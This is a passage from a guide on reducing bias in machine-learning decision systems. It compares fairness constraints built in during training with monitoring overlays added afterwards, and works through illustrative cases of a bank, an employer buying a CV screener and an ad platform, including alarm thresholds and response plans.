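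*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) examined open-source projects that used fairness libraries on real-world problems. Among those that tried to reduce bias, 44.8% intervened in training, 37.9% changed the data and 17.2% corrected outputs. These percentages probably describe only about 29 projects, all of which had chosen to use a fairness library. Their developers could usually train their own models, so the figures don't show what an employer with a vendor's model does. Corrections after training are similarly uncommon in research. *BiasGuard* (2025), which proposes a correcting overlay for models already in use, cites a survey in which only about 16% of studies on reducing bias explored them.

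Lenders have more experience with such choices. For *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, interviewed firms, consulted more than 75 experts and ran experiments with two Stanford professors. Lenders traditionally look for the inputs that contribute most to a disparity, then drop or adjust them. In the experiments, automated searches generated many alternative models and found some that were more accurate and had smaller disparities. But lenders hesitated to use some of the newer methods because regulators had not clarified whether they could use data on race and sex in ways that differed from the traditional approach. The results support planning a search during development, when the lender is already training models.

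The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, also advised organisations to decide and document their approach to bias from the start of a project (ICO, 2023). Its guidance on fairness in AI listed changes to the data, the training and the finished model as options, without ranking them. The guidance covers data protection but not equality law, and British organisations should check for a later version before relying on it.

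### Eight questions, in order

None of these studies tests a procedure for choosing between a built-in constraint and an overlay. The order below is the author's suggestion. It begins with the questions that can rule out a design, so that the organisation doesn't spend time comparing methods it cannot use.

1. Which of the three requirements applies: a ban on an input, a ban on proxies or a limit on unequal results? For a limit on unequal results, the organisation has to choose a measure and a number, without which it can neither write a constraint nor set an alarm.

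2. Can the organisation train the model, or only buy it? A buyer can have a built-in constraint only if the vendor supplies one. It should ask for scores as well as decisions, in case it needs to correct the outputs.

3. May the organisation use group data in training, in testing or at decision time? US law largely rules out using race at decision time in lending and hiring, and with it most correcting overlays. An organisation that may use the data only for testing can still run a monitor and choose among finished models.

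4. How many decisions arrive each month? The number in the smallest group largely determines how soon a monitor can detect a gap. If that takes longer than the model will be in use, the monitor cannot be the main safeguard.

5. How late does the organisation learn the outcomes? If repayment takes three years, the lender cannot rely on a monitor for equalized odds and has to test on past loans before release.

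6. How much harm occurs before an alarm? A rough estimate of the number of people affected is the gap, multiplied by the number of applicants per month from the disadvantaged group and the number of months until the alarm. With a gap of 12 points, 100 such applicants a month and a wait of six months, the answer is 0.12 × 100 × 6 = 72 people. The organisation also has to consider what each of them loses. Someone who misses an advertisement today may see it tomorrow, but someone refused a mortgage may lose the house.

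7. How fast do conditions drift? If they change faster than the organisation can retrain, a test passed before release is soon out of date. If they are stable for years, a constraint keeps its value and a monitor has less to find.

8. Who can stop the system? An alarm achieves nothing unless the person who receives it may pause the model and has something to use in its place. If only the vendor can restore an earlier version, the contract has to require the vendor to do so.

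### Planning the alarm and the response

The alarm threshold depends on the usual gap, the size of gap that the organisation wants to catch, and the amount by which the measured gap varies by chance. If the threshold is close to the usual gap, there will be many false alarms. If it is far above, the monitor will miss real changes. For an alarm that only starts an investigation, the ordinary standard error is a reasonable guide:

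standard error of the gap = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂),

where *p* is a group's approval rate and *n* its number of decisions in the period. An organisation that wants to guarantee how often its alarms are false needs the wider intervals described earlier.

The organisation should also write down before launch how it will respond to an alarm. The plan should name the person who receives the alarm, set a deadline for checking whether the data are right, and specify how decisions will be made in the meantime. It should also set the conditions for putting the model back into use. If the replacement is an older model or a human reviewer, the organisation has to test that too, because either may discriminate more than the model it replaces.

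The engineers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed treated a loss of service as an emergency, but did not treat a fairness problem as one. A fairness alarm that goes only to an advisory team may therefore be handled after other work.

### Three worked cases

The author made up the three organisations below. Their designs and numbers are illustrations, not recommendations from the studies.

| Question | Bank training a credit model | Employer buying a CV screener | Platform with daily updates |
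|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Race is not an input, and the approval gap is small | Names have no effect, and selection rates are similar | Job ads reach men and women in proportion to the eligible audience |
| Train or buy | Trains | Buys | Trains |
| Use of group data | Testing, and training if its lawyers agree | Testing only | Measuring audiences |
| Decisions per month | 2,000 applications, 500 from the smaller group | 400 applications, 80 from the smaller group | Delivery of 60,000 job ads |
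| Delay before outcomes | Years | Months | None, because the measure is who saw the ad |
| Harm before an alarm | Up to three months of refused home loans | Up to a year of missed interviews | About a day of skewed delivery |
| Speed of change | Months | Whenever the vendor updates | Daily |
| Who can stop it | Head of credit risk | Head of recruitment | Engineer on call |

**The bank** makes home loans in the United States, so it has records of applicants' race. It should search for a less discriminatory alternative before it releases a model, as described earlier, and then run a passive monitor. If its lawyers accept the use of race in training, the developers can use the reductions method to train some of the candidate models. Otherwise they train all of them without race. The compliance office chooses among the candidates, tests its choice on fresh data and keeps the second-best candidate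 in reserve.

Suppose the chosen model has a gap of 3 points. In a quarter, the bank decides on 4,500 applicants from the larger group and 1,500 from the smaller. With approval rates near 50%, the standard error of the gap is about 1.5 points. The choice of threshold then makes a large difference:

| Alarm threshold | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year | Chance of catching a true gap of 8 points in one quarter |
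|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 31% | 98% |
| 6 points | 9% | 91% |
| 7 points | 1% | 75% |

The bank chooses 6 points. If the gap rises to 8 points because the model has become stricter with the smaller group, the bank will refuse about 75 more of that group's members in a quarter (0.05 × 1,500).

When the alarm goes off, the compliance office has a week to check the data and find out whether loan officers' overrides caused the change. In the meantime, staff re-examine borderline refusals from every group. If the model caused a gap that the bank cannot justify, the bank switches to the reserve model and starts retraining, but does not introduce separate cut-offs by race.

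At the start, the bank records the accuracy and gap of every candidate model, along with the reasons for its choice, in case someone later claims that a fairer model was available. It also records the gap under its previous way of deciding, so that it can show whether the new model narrowed or widened the gap.

The employer cannot constrain the vendor's model, and US law forbids it to adjust scores by race or sex. It can test the screener before buying it and then run a passive monitor. The test should cover everything from the uploaded CV to the shortlist, including the employer's own cut-off. Sharma and Molamohammadi explain that a program that extracts information from CVs may show no bias by itself but contribute to discrimination once the employer combines it with a particular ranking program and cut-off.

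The employer runs the name-swap test on 2,000 pairs of CVs made from past applications. If the screener's decision changes with the name in about 6% of pairs, the standard error of the gap is √(0.06 / 2,000), or about 0.55 points. The employer sets the alarm at 1.5 points in either direction. Chance alone would trigger it in fewer than one test in 100, and a true gap of 2.5 points would trigger it about 97% of the time.

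The employer also counts the screener's live decisions by group, using a voluntary form that recruiters can't see. If the screener selected 20% of applicants in both groups on average, the smaller group's observed rate would still fall below four fifths of the larger group's in about 7.5% of quarters, but in only about 0.2% of full years. The employer therefore runs another paired test and reviews some rejected CVs if the ratio is low for one quarter, and suspends the screener if it is low over a year.

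If the screener fails the first test, the employer does not buy it. If it fails after an update, the employer goes back to the earlier version or has recruiters read the CVs. The monitor keeps counting in either case, since recruiters can discriminate too.

The employer repeats the paired test after every update. According to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), outside auditors of commercial systems almost always build the test by hand and run it once. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes software that runs alongside a deployed applicant tracking system and audits individual decisions, which would make frequent checks easier.

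At the start, the employer records the model's version, the vacancy text, its instructions to the model, the cut-off and the test results. It also keeps the vendor's answers to the ICO's suggested questions for buyers about which groups the training data covered, what biases the vendor had found and what fairness tests it had run. An independent audit would be stronger evidence. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes an audit of pymetrics, a hiring vendor, that examined whether the company had correctly implemented its own four-fifths test. The employer should secure the right to such an audit in the contract, because New York City's law lets vendors refuse one by citing trade secrets.

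**The platform** trains a new model every night to predict who will click on its ads. It needs an overlay that corrects ad delivery during the day, as Meta's does, and a monitor that checks the results. It should also try adding a constraint to training, which would not require a separate retraining project because it already retrains nightly.

The platform sets a limit on how far any ad's audience may differ from the eligible audience, and bases the alarm on the percentage of job ads that exceed it. It doesn't use an average over all job ads because ads for lorry drivers that reach mostly men could cancel out ads for nurses that reach mostly women. Suppose 2,000 job ads finish each day and 10% of them normally exceed the limit. The standard error of this percentage is about 0.67 points. If the alarm goes off at 12%, about three standard errors above normal, the platform can expect one false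 alarm every two years. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 a year, and the engineers would soon ignore them.

When the alarm sounds, the software automatically restores the last model that passed, and the engineer on call investigates. If the older model fails too, the cause is probably a change in the ads or the audience, and the engineer can pause the ads that are furthest outside the limit. The platform has to compare each day's result with the level at launch, because a gap that grows slightly every day never looks much larger than the previous day's.

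Before launch, the platform runs a randomised test of the overlay on ads that are not subject to anti-discrimination law. It records how many people in each group the ads reach with and without the overlay, so that it can detect levelling down. It also keeps a copy of each day's model and the definition of the eligible audience. Even with good records, a risk remains because the model learns from clicks and the overlay changes who has the chance to click. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that correcting outputs may leave the cause of a bias in place and create new feedback loops.

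### Whether to start with the overlay or the constraint

The main argument for starting with an overlay is speed. An organisation can attach a monitor to a vendor's model on the first day, provided it can obtain the model's decisions and the group membership of the people affected. Another department or an outside body can run the monitor, which makes it more independent of the developers, and the organisation can switch it off without changing the model. Monitoring can also show which groups a constraint should cover. Of the practitioners whom Holstein and colleagues asked, 62% said that more help in identifying the relevant groups would be very useful. A team that constrains its model only for race and sex may not learn until after release that the model treats older or disabled applicants badly.

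Starting with a constraint can prevent harm. With only a monitor, the organisation has to repair a system it already depends on while the harm continues. Suppose the bank had no reserve model and needed two more quarters after the alarm to retrain and validate a new one. At 75 extra refusals a quarter, the total would rise from 75 to 225. If the bank had found the same problem during development, fixing it might have taken one more round of training.

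The interviews cast doubt on plans to "monitor now and constrain later". Boufaied and colleagues quote a manager who said that fairness would lose priority unless someone explicitly framed it as a product requirement. An engineer in the platform study feared that applying a standard fairness method to a deployed system could badly reduce its performance, which would be "a disaster". An organisation that starts with an overlay should therefore set a date to review that choice and decide in advance how large a gap will require retraining.

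An organisation that trains its own model and makes decisions with serious consequences should normally build in a constraint that limits disparity before release. An organisation that can only buy its model can reasonably start with an overlay. So can one where each decision does little harm, an alarm would come within days and an earlier version of the model is ready to use. An organisation needs both if wrong decisions are serious and conditions drift, because the constraint reduces the harm at launch and the overlay can detect later changes.

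A small employer with 20 applicants a month may not be able to rely on either a monitor or a model with built-in constraints. It makes too few decisions for a monitor and has too little data to train or certify a model. It can still run paired tests, because it can make as many altered CVs as it needs, and it can have a person read every application that the screener rejects.
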